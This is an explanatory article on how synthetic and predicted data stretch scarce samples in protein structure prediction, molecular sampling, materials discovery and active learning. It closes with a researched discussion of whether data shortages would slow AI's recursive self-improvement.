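| System | Predicted structures | Main source of the predictions | Predicted share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 356,000 | An earlier version of itself | 75% of examples |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | About 41 million | AlphaFold 2 | About 50% of examples |
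| Boltz-2 (2025) | Over 5 million | AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-1 | 40% of examples |
| SeedFold (2025) | 26.4 million | AlphaFold 2 | 50% of examples |
| OpenFold3 (2025) | About 13 million | AlphaFold 2 | About 97% of structures |

One reason for the increase is a change in design. Part of AlphaFold 2 has a built-in assumption that turning or moving a protein does not change its shape. AlphaFold 3 replaced that part with a general-purpose transformer, which has to learn this from examples. AlphaFold 2's predictions can supply those examples, much as rotated photographs do for an image classifier, though they add little new information about nature.

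*SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, gives this as the reason for its own 26.4 million predictions, which it combined with 180,540 experimental structures. In ByteDance's tests, the system outperformed AlphaFold 3 on most tasks involving proteins. The team had also made the network wider, so the additional data may explain only part of the improvement. *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* describes a more direct test, in which removing the predictions partway through training immediately reduced accuracy on the structure of individual proteins. However, Boltz-1 used only experimental structures for its last 15,000 training steps, so developers do not agree that predictions are necessary until the end of training.

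Predicted structures also share errors that adding more of them will not remove. According to the survey *Learning Structure, Energy, and Dynamics* (2026), they mostly show a single static shape, though real proteins move between several, and some contain physically impossible arrangements of atoms. AlphaFold 3 tended to predict compact structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To counter this, its developers added predictions from an older model, which showed these parts as loose ribbons, to the training data. They trained AlphaFold 3's confidence estimates only on experimental structures, since nobody knows the true error of a prediction for an unmeasured protein.

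Stricter filtering does not always help. *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity in Fully Atomistic De Novo Protein Design* (2025) describes a model that invents proteins. The model did not improve when it was trained only on predicted structures that passed a test of whether a protein could be designed to fold that way. It did improve after one program wrote new sequences for the structures and another predicted the structures again, so that each sequence matched its structure better.

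AlphaFold 2 had a median error of only 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 proteins with no close relative among its training structures, but it is much less accurate when few related sequences are known. Most of SeedFold's predictions, 23 million, are for proteins from environmental microbes, and only 2 million of those fit into the groups of an existing database of AlphaFold predictions. The 23 million add a great deal of variety, but hardly anyone has measured the structures of such proteins, so it is hard to say how many of the predictions are right.

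### From 4,000 measurements to 400,000

The closest match to the gripper plan is a much smaller project. *Reliable prediction of protein–protein binding affinity changes upon mutations with Pythia-PPI* (2025) started with about 4,000 measurements of the effect of a mutation on how strongly two proteins bind. A model trained on these measurements predicted the effect of every possible mutation at the sites where the proteins in the dataset touch. This produced nearly 400,000 samples, the same hundredfold increase as in the gripper plan. A final model trained on the enlarged set was more accurate.

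The predictions contained no new measurements. They all concerned pairs of proteins already in the dataset, most of which had only a few dozen measured mutations each. The final model probably improved by making better use of those measurements and of the proteins' known structures, as in the earlier examples of smoothing. This explanation gives little reason to expect the same improvement on proteins unlike any in the dataset.

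*NeoaPred* (2024) added more outside information. It predicts the structure of complexes in which a short protein fragment is attached to a molecule that displays it to the immune system. The team predicted 48,930 structures and kept the 7,860 with the highest confidence. Nobody had determined these structures by experiment, but the team had chosen complexes that a database already listed as binding strongly.

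### A formula instead of examples

In some problems, scientists have no example states at all but do have a formula that says how likely each state is. A molecule in a warm environment keeps changing shape, and it spends more time in shapes with low energy. The probability of a state x is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/τ) / Z,

where E(x) is the energy of the state and τ represents the temperature. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is usually too hard to calculate, but it cancels when comparing two states. A state whose energy is lower by τ, for example, is about 2.7 times as likely.

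The formula can rate any proposed state, but it does not list the likely ones. The traditional way to find them is to make many small changes to a state, accepting or rejecting each one according to how it affects the energy. This can take a very long time. An ordinary generator would be much faster, but it would need examples of likely states to train on.

Havens, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint Sampling*, train a generator without any such examples. It repeats the following steps:

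1. The generator starts from a fixed point and makes many small movements, each combining random noise with a push that the network has learned. The result is a proposed state.
2. A program calculates the slope of the energy at that state, which shows how to move the atoms to lower the energy.
3. The system stores the state and its slope.
4. It uses the stored records to adjust the network many times, then generates new states.

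The slopes direct the generator towards low energies, while the noise keeps it from producing the same state every time. Havens and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the process settles only when the generator produces states with the probabilities in the formula.

This avoids the circular argument in the same way as AlphaZero, with the energy formula in place of the rules of Go. But instead of more samples, the generator needs repeated energy calculations using the formula, and each one takes computing time.

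Adjoint Sampling's main advance was to reduce the number of energy calculations. For every adjustment of the network, two earlier methods calculate the energy once per state, and another, iDEM, calculates it 512 times. Adjoint Sampling needs one calculation for every 500 adjustments because it reuses the stored slopes. In a test with 13 particles, the energies of its states were also much closer to the correct distribution than iDEM's. With 55 particles, the advantage was smaller and the margins of error overlapped.

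Those tests used simple formulas. For real molecules, calculating the energy with DFT, the slow quantum method described earlier, would have taken too much computing, so the team used eSEN, a network trained on a large set of DFT results to predict the energy. The generator still needed no example states, but eSEN had needed many samples that took a lot of computing to produce. As with any learned checker, errors can mislead the generator: if eSEN predicts a low energy for an unrealistic shape, the generator will learn to produce that shape.

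The team then tested whether the generator could find the stable shapes of molecules it had not trained on. A version that only rotates parts of the molecule around their bonds found 85% of the reference shapes in one collection, compared with 73% for RDKit, a widely used chemistry program. In a second collection of drug-like molecules, it found 73%, compared with RDKit's 64%. It produced wrong shapes about as often as RDKit did. About 70% of its shapes in the first collection and 68% in the second were close to a reference.

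### GNoME's search for crystals

Researchers can also use a learned model to choose which computationally demanding calculations to run. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) did this in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* to look for stable crystals, meaning ones that could not reach a lower energy by separating into other known materials.

GNoME is a set of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy, used in a propose-and-check loop. In each round, a program proposes candidates, mostly by replacing elements in known crystals. It produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. GNoME selects the most promising, and a quantum calculation, density functional theory (DFT), checks them by computing their energies. The results for both stable and unstable crystals become training data for the next round, and the stable crystals also provide new starting points.

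The first networks learned from about 69,000 materials, and less than 6% of the structures they selected proved stable. After six rounds the share was above 80%, which reduced the number of DFT calculations per discovery at least thirteenfold. When GNoME was given only a chemical formula, without the arrangement of the atoms, its hit rate rose from under 3% to 33%. The networks made the search more efficient, but all the new information came from DFT.

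The networks also became more useful outside their training data. They made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements, although the training set had none with more than four.

Merchant and colleagues counted 2.2 million structures as stable relative to those in an existing database, the Materials Project. When they also compared the new structures with one another, only 381,000, or about 17%, remained stable. Future discoveries may rule out some of these too.

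Their checker is also only approximate. When the team repeated calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals still had lower energy than the materials they might separate into. The figure for the Materials Project was 90%, so the search had selected only slightly for errors in the less accurate calculation. Better evidence comes from other researchers, who had independently made 736 of the crystals in laboratories. That is a tiny share of the total, but nobody had set out to test GNoME's list.

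### An automated laboratory and the dispute over novelty

Testing a predicted crystal by making it is much slower than calculating its energy. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, attempted 58 crystals and reported making 43. It classed 36 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the intended crystal made up less than half of the product. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* (2025) gives these figures and describes the 58 targets as GNoME crystals.

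The same paper disputes how new the products were. Using a measure of the geometric difference between crystals, a computer search took a few seconds to find a close match for all 43 in a database of known structures. Two were already in the database with the same composition. Many of the others differed from a known crystal because similar elements had been swapped. One, made of yttrium, indium, gallium and oxygen, closely resembles a known crystal that has gallium in place of the indium. An earlier critique had raised four kinds of problem with the 36 successes, but listed only three of the 36 as previously reported.

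Such near-copies are to be expected from a program that swaps elements in known crystals. They can still be useful, since a small change in composition can alter a material's properties, but they add less to knowledge than the word "discovery" suggests. However, Merchant and colleagues report more than 45,500 structural types that were not in the Materials Project, which had about 8,000 types. They say that simply replacing one element with another throughout a crystal could not have produced these. A-Lab's 43 products are too few to show how much of GNoME's whole list is new.

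Physical experiments lag far behind calculations in number. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* (2026), a review, lists a search of three linked groups of chemicals that used 1,000 experiments. A laboratory working at that scale cannot check hundreds of thousands of predictions, so its choice of which ones to test matters a great deal.

### Ten tests instead of two thousand

GNoME is an example of *active learning*, in which a system chooses each new sample by how informative it is likely to be. A simple problem shows the largest possible gain. Suppose the gripper holds a wet glass only if its force, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds some threshold, and the company wants to find that threshold to within 1/1,000.

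The first trial uses a force of 0.5. If the glass slips, the threshold is above 0.5, so the next trial uses 0.75. If it holds, the next uses 0.25. Each trial halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so after ten trials the range is

1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

If the company chose the forces at random, the threshold would lie between the highest force that failed and the lowest that worked. After m tests, the gap between those two forces would be about 2/m on average, so narrowing it to 1/1,000 would take about 2,000 tests. According to the general rule for this problem in *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 chosen tests are as good as m random ones, so 12 chosen tests would match 2,000 random ones.

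The difference is how much the company learns from each trial. When it tests the middle of the remaining range, both outcomes are equally likely, so the trial provides one bit of information. After 1,000 random trials, the remaining range is about 1/500, so the next random force has only a 0.2% chance of falling inside it. If the force falls outside, the company already knows what will happen.

This method relies on two strong assumptions, that there is a single threshold and that every trial gives the right result. The review *Active Learning* (2020) notes that simple halving performs badly with even a little noise. If each trial has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result, all ten are right only 35% of the time, and one early mistake permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The company could repeat each trial five times and accept the majority result. It would then need 50 trials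 and find the right range about 92% of the time, which is still far better than random testing.

Repeating trials is enough as long as each result is much more reliable than a coin flip. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) cites proofs that savings of this kind are still possible when noise is that low. But near the threshold, a real glass might slip 51% of the time at one force and 49% at a slightly higher one. The company would need about 6,800 trials at a single force to be 95% sure that the more frequent result in its trials was also the more likely one. That would wipe out most of the saving, so a sensible company would accept a less exact threshold.

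The gain can also disappear when the rule has more parts. Suppose a grip works only within a narrow band of angles that covers 1/1,000 of the range. A failed trial then does not show whether the angle was too large or too small, so the company cannot start halving the range until one trial succeeds. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance of a first success would take about 3,000 random trials. Spacing the angles evenly would cut this to about 1,000, but no choice of angles could do much better. Once the company had found a working angle, halving would quickly locate both edges of the band. *Active Learning* reports a related result for rules that depend on two or more quantities. In the worst case, the number of chosen tests needed grows in proportion to the precision required, just as the number of random tests does.

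A third problem arises when the model cannot represent the true rule. It may be looking for a single threshold that does not exist, and *Active Learning* says that the very large savings then typically vanish. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that noise can also trap systems that always test the case they are most uncertain about. A grip that holds half the time always looks uncertain, so the system may keep testing it although further trials teach it nothing useful. Letting the system decline to answer in such cases can restore the large savings.

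For the gripper company, choosing trials still has one clear advantage over generating them. An engineer who suspects a problem with wet glasses can wet one and test it, instead of waiting for a wet glass to turn up in random trials. At 50 trials per object, the company's budget of 1,000 trials would be enough to measure the necessary force for 20 objects, but someone would have to know which 20 to test.

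## Whether scarce samples would stop AI from improving itself

A learning algorithm that needed far fewer trials would also solve the gripper company's problem, and some researchers expect AI systems to invent one. They think AI could take over AI research and then improve itself faster and faster. Hartmann rejected this idea, arguing that somebody has to test new knowledge in the real world, which is slow. The dispute has since become more specific, but both sides still rely mainly on arguments and forecasts. This kind of self-improvement has not happened, and researchers have tested few of the steps it would require.

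### Automating AI research first

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would only have to do AI research, not every job, to speed up its own development. People can do this research on computers, without robots or laboratories. Each generation of AI researchers would then develop a better one. If this loop sped up inside a data centre with a roughly fixed number of chips, it would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

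Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* (2026) at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help.

AI research suits the propose-and-check loop because a system can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Experts in AI research also work at the company developing the system. But practice at AI research produces no samples of nursing, negotiation or handling wet glasses, so a system might improve very quickly at its own development and remain poor at most other work.

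### The case that data would hold AI back

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that AI has become much better at learning from each sample. He thinks recent progress came mainly from more and better data. A model can learn from a checker's feedback only if some of its attempts are right, so developers first pay people to demonstrate the skill. Patel writes that each skill takes hundreds of experts, even one as narrow as turning old documents into tidy Word files.

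He also notes that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect a model's answers through its public interface but can't see how its developers trained it, so he infers that data matters more than method. This inference is uncertain because rivals can also learn methods from publications and from employees who switch companies.

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience.

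Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that other sceptics make the same circular argument about messy real situations, which current models don't understand well enough to simulate. Even digital practice tasks can be hard to produce. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them for AI developers, told the news site that the company's security work depends on a few expert testers and warned that rushing would produce "slop".

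Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the most direct objection to the idea that better algorithms could overcome the shortage. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that even a huge gain in sample efficiency is useless if there are no relevant samples. The internet contains plenty of advice about raising money for a company, for example, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is itself the finished work.

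Reed adds that an isolated system could not tell whether it was improving at tasks it did not understand. He notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. For other work, some of the data does not exist until customers or opponents react to what the system does.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

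A million-fold gap is weaker evidence than it seems for the reply to Hartmann that much better algorithms must be possible, because the size of the gap depends on what counts as a sample and, as Hartmann objected, people do not start from nothing.

Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much people rely on what they already know by changing the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked familiar. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 when the main visual clues were hidden. A fair comparison with AI would therefore count the years in which a person learned what ladders are for, and perhaps the evolution that prepared the brain to learn it.

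Patel replies that evolution can't have stored much knowledge in advance, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. The genome is too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain, but a short assumption can still replace many samples. In the earlier bell-curve example, a one-line assumption about the curve's shape and width made 1,000 samples as useful as 70,000.

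People also learn from their senses. The eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, so a 12-year-old has received more than ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, assuming about four bits per token. Patel's estimate, in tokens, is much lower. He points out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, which suggests that the amount of sensory data does not explain the difference.

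A third explanation is that the brain is simply a larger network, since larger networks need less data. Patel tests this with a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

L is a model's error in predicting text, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. When developers divide their computing power between N and D in the best way, the parameter term is β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term, and could reach the same error with less data by a factor of

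(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

Readers of Patel's essay questioned whether error in predicting the next word is a good measure of how efficiently a model learns. People are worse than language models at this task, so they would look inefficient too. A small fall in prediction error might also make a model much faster at learning new tasks. After their long initial training, models can already learn some things, such as an unfamiliar notation, from a few examples in their instructions.

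A self-driving car's network also has to run on a computer inside the car, so it is far smaller than a brain and may need more data for that reason alone.

These objections probably explain much of the million-fold gap, but not all of it. Patel's best evidence is about skills added after initial training. An educated person can learn another programming language without 100 teachers, but developers still hire large teams of experts to teach a trained model a new skill. No one has shown that a general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and games, then learn to drive in 30 hours.

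The forecast also depends on why people learn so efficiently. If it is because their brains are larger and process each experience more thoroughly, AI might need many more chips to match them, and the supply of chips hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, answered the sceptics in September with Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

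| Shortage | Example for the gripper | Davidson's view of its effect on a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: too few samples of a familiar kind | More trials with cups and books | Not significant |
| Quality: too few samples that show the skill done well | Trials by a more skilled operator | A slowdown once AI has to improve on the best human examples |
| Coverage: no samples of some knowledge or skill | Trials with wet glasses | A slowdown when AI invents techniques that people have not written about |

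Davidson argues that a limited quantity of data wouldn't stop AI from improving itself, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. Researchers can also use the same dataset for many experiments. With a nearly fixed number of chips, a company couldn't train on ever larger datasets anyway.

Davidson is more concerned about quality. Developers now improve their data by filtering out bad examples and paying experts for good ones. This works only up to what he calls the *human-quality ceiling*, the level of the best data that people's skills and products can readily supply. Above that level, AI would have to construct better examples itself, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time. He expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

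The shortage of coverage leads to what Davidson calls the *paradigm tax*. Today's models learned about the transformer network from millions of articles, discussions and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such body of material would exist. A few AI-written papers would not be enough for a system that needs many examples to learn. AI would have to write a large and varied body of material about each new technique, or learn from fewer examples. Until then, it might be worse at using its own inventions than at using human ones.

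Davidson argues that data shortages would slow AI's self-improvement without preventing it from speeding up. In an example from Forethought's newsletter, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a data shortage made each step 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step would still be four times as fast as the first. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the whole intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

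For the rest of the economy, he relies on AI to discover a learning algorithm that needs about as few samples as a person does, or fewer. He sees four possible routes: better training from scratch, better learning from material in a model's instructions, synthetic data, and an entirely new approach. The synthetic data route includes learning inside world models, which is how Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds without playing the game.

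Davidson expects such an algorithm to work well outside the data centre, even though trained networks often do badly on unfamiliar tasks. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced an expert network for each game. The transformer began as a method for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters but also works for abstract mathematics. AI companies could test this directly by developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, then trying it on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones.

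The new algorithm would still need samples of each job. Davidson calculates that 1,000 workers recording their screens and surroundings for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such data with an AI developer that also serves their competitors. He thinks many would agree if the resulting system worked only for them, and that those who refused would struggle against rivals who accepted. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

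He concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, before any intelligence explosion begins. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that shows how good researchers decide what to try.

### What the reply depends on

The argument that progress would still speed up assumes that the handicap stays the same from step to step. In Davidson's example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the two steps to cancel the acceleration. But if each step were only 20% shorter than the one before, 25% growth in the handicap per step would cancel it. Nobody has measured how much the steps would shorten or how fast the handicap would grow. The handicap might grow as new techniques build on others that people never wrote about, or it might disappear once AI learns efficiently, as Davidson expects.

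Davidson's reply depends even more on the new algorithm. People are proof that efficient learning is physically possible, but that doesn't tell us how long it would take to reproduce. One reader of Patel's essay suggested that it might take $100 trillion of research. Davidson writes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved, and he is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people.

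EfficientZero was about 500 times as sample-efficient as DQN in Atari games, but the language-model experiments by Kim and colleagues improved sample efficiency by a factor of about five at best. Seven fivefold gains would have to multiply together to reach a factor of about 78,000, and gains from different methods often overlap.

Another of Patel's readers called the plan circular, because it relies on AI that learns inefficiently to discover efficient learning. This problem is easier to solve than the gripper company's, because researchers can test a new algorithm by training a model and measuring how well it does. An AI that learns inefficiently could therefore find a better algorithm by trial and error, as evolution found the human method. The difficulty is the computing power each test takes, particularly if an algorithm's advantage appears only in large models.

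Davidson acknowledges that some past improvements worked well only with more computing power, and that if this is true of many, a fixed number of chips could very plausibly block the explosion. He counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than of data, but it would have the same effect on a search for sample efficiency.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the explosion could begin before AI learned about as efficiently as people. Good research depends on judgement about what to try next, and researchers have to update that judgement as their field changes. A system that needs thousands of examples to do so would always be behind. Davidson replied, in effect, that AI could compensate with speed, numerous copies and constant testing, or leave such decisions to people for a while.

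His examples of algorithms that transfer are also weaker than they look. AlphaZero's method worked for several games, but it needed a vast number of matches to learn each one. Transformers can control robots, but only after training on a great deal of robot data or related video. So an algorithm can work in a new field without being sample-efficient there. Only the human example shows sample efficiency carrying over to very different tasks.

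Before Davidson's article, Reed had argued that judging a learning algorithm requires a varied set of real problems. This objection is weaker because, as with the gripper, testing takes far fewer samples than training unless the events of interest are rare.

The plan to record 1,000 workers for four months would produce about 670,000 hours of recordings per job, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Generalist already has recordings of similar length, though spread over many activities, but they did not make its robots reliable at every task. With current methods, then, 300 years of experience may not be enough, and Davidson's estimate applies only if the better algorithm arrives first.

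The recordings would also miss some situations. An event that a worker meets once in 1,000 years has only about a 28% chance of appearing in 333 years of recordings. Most human workers have never met it either, but they can often manage by drawing on other experience, and the new algorithm would need to do the same.

Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would probably fail. He expects such setbacks to add several years to the process. So the two sides disagree more about how long it would take than about whether it could eventually be done.

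### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Some measurements exist for the first part of the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether improvements in AI raise research productivity enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

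By their estimate, making training 1% more efficient raises the score by about 0.065 points. Past growth rates suggest that 1% more research effort eventually makes training about 1% more efficient. For AI's self-improvement to sustain itself, that 0.065-point gain must therefore increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

The best estimate Cunningham and colleagues could make is that productivity rises 9% with each point AI models gain. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, and the estimate spreads the fourfold gain evenly over those points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in another survey they cite, would give about 4% per point.

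The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on an assumption that training becomes three times as efficient each year, but their paper also lists estimates of 2.5 and 10 times. Changing only that number in the formula gives thresholds of 18% and 7%. With the 7% threshold, 9% would be enough for acceleration. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They do not find the evidence overwhelming for any particular bottleneck, including data.

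The calculation does not separately measure the effect of scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis in which most past progress came from better data, and another in which most of it came from getting more out of existing data. They think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check. Broad abilities, which matter for the rest of the economy, might lag if they depend on data that is harder to get.

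Other figures mostly show how much researchers use AI. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The chart does not show how much faster the research went.

A test by METR comes closer to measuring discovery. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it further. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such systems to robots that help harvest apples but pick only the low-hanging fruit.

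The contest rewards speed, so it does not test whether AI can reduce the amount of data training requires. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for more direct evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and one reader suggested studying data efficiency and generalisation. Researchers could give AI systems a fixed dataset and computing budget, and measure how much of the data the systems' best new algorithm could do without. They could then test that algorithm on a task new to the systems, such as learning to grip household objects from 1,000 trials.
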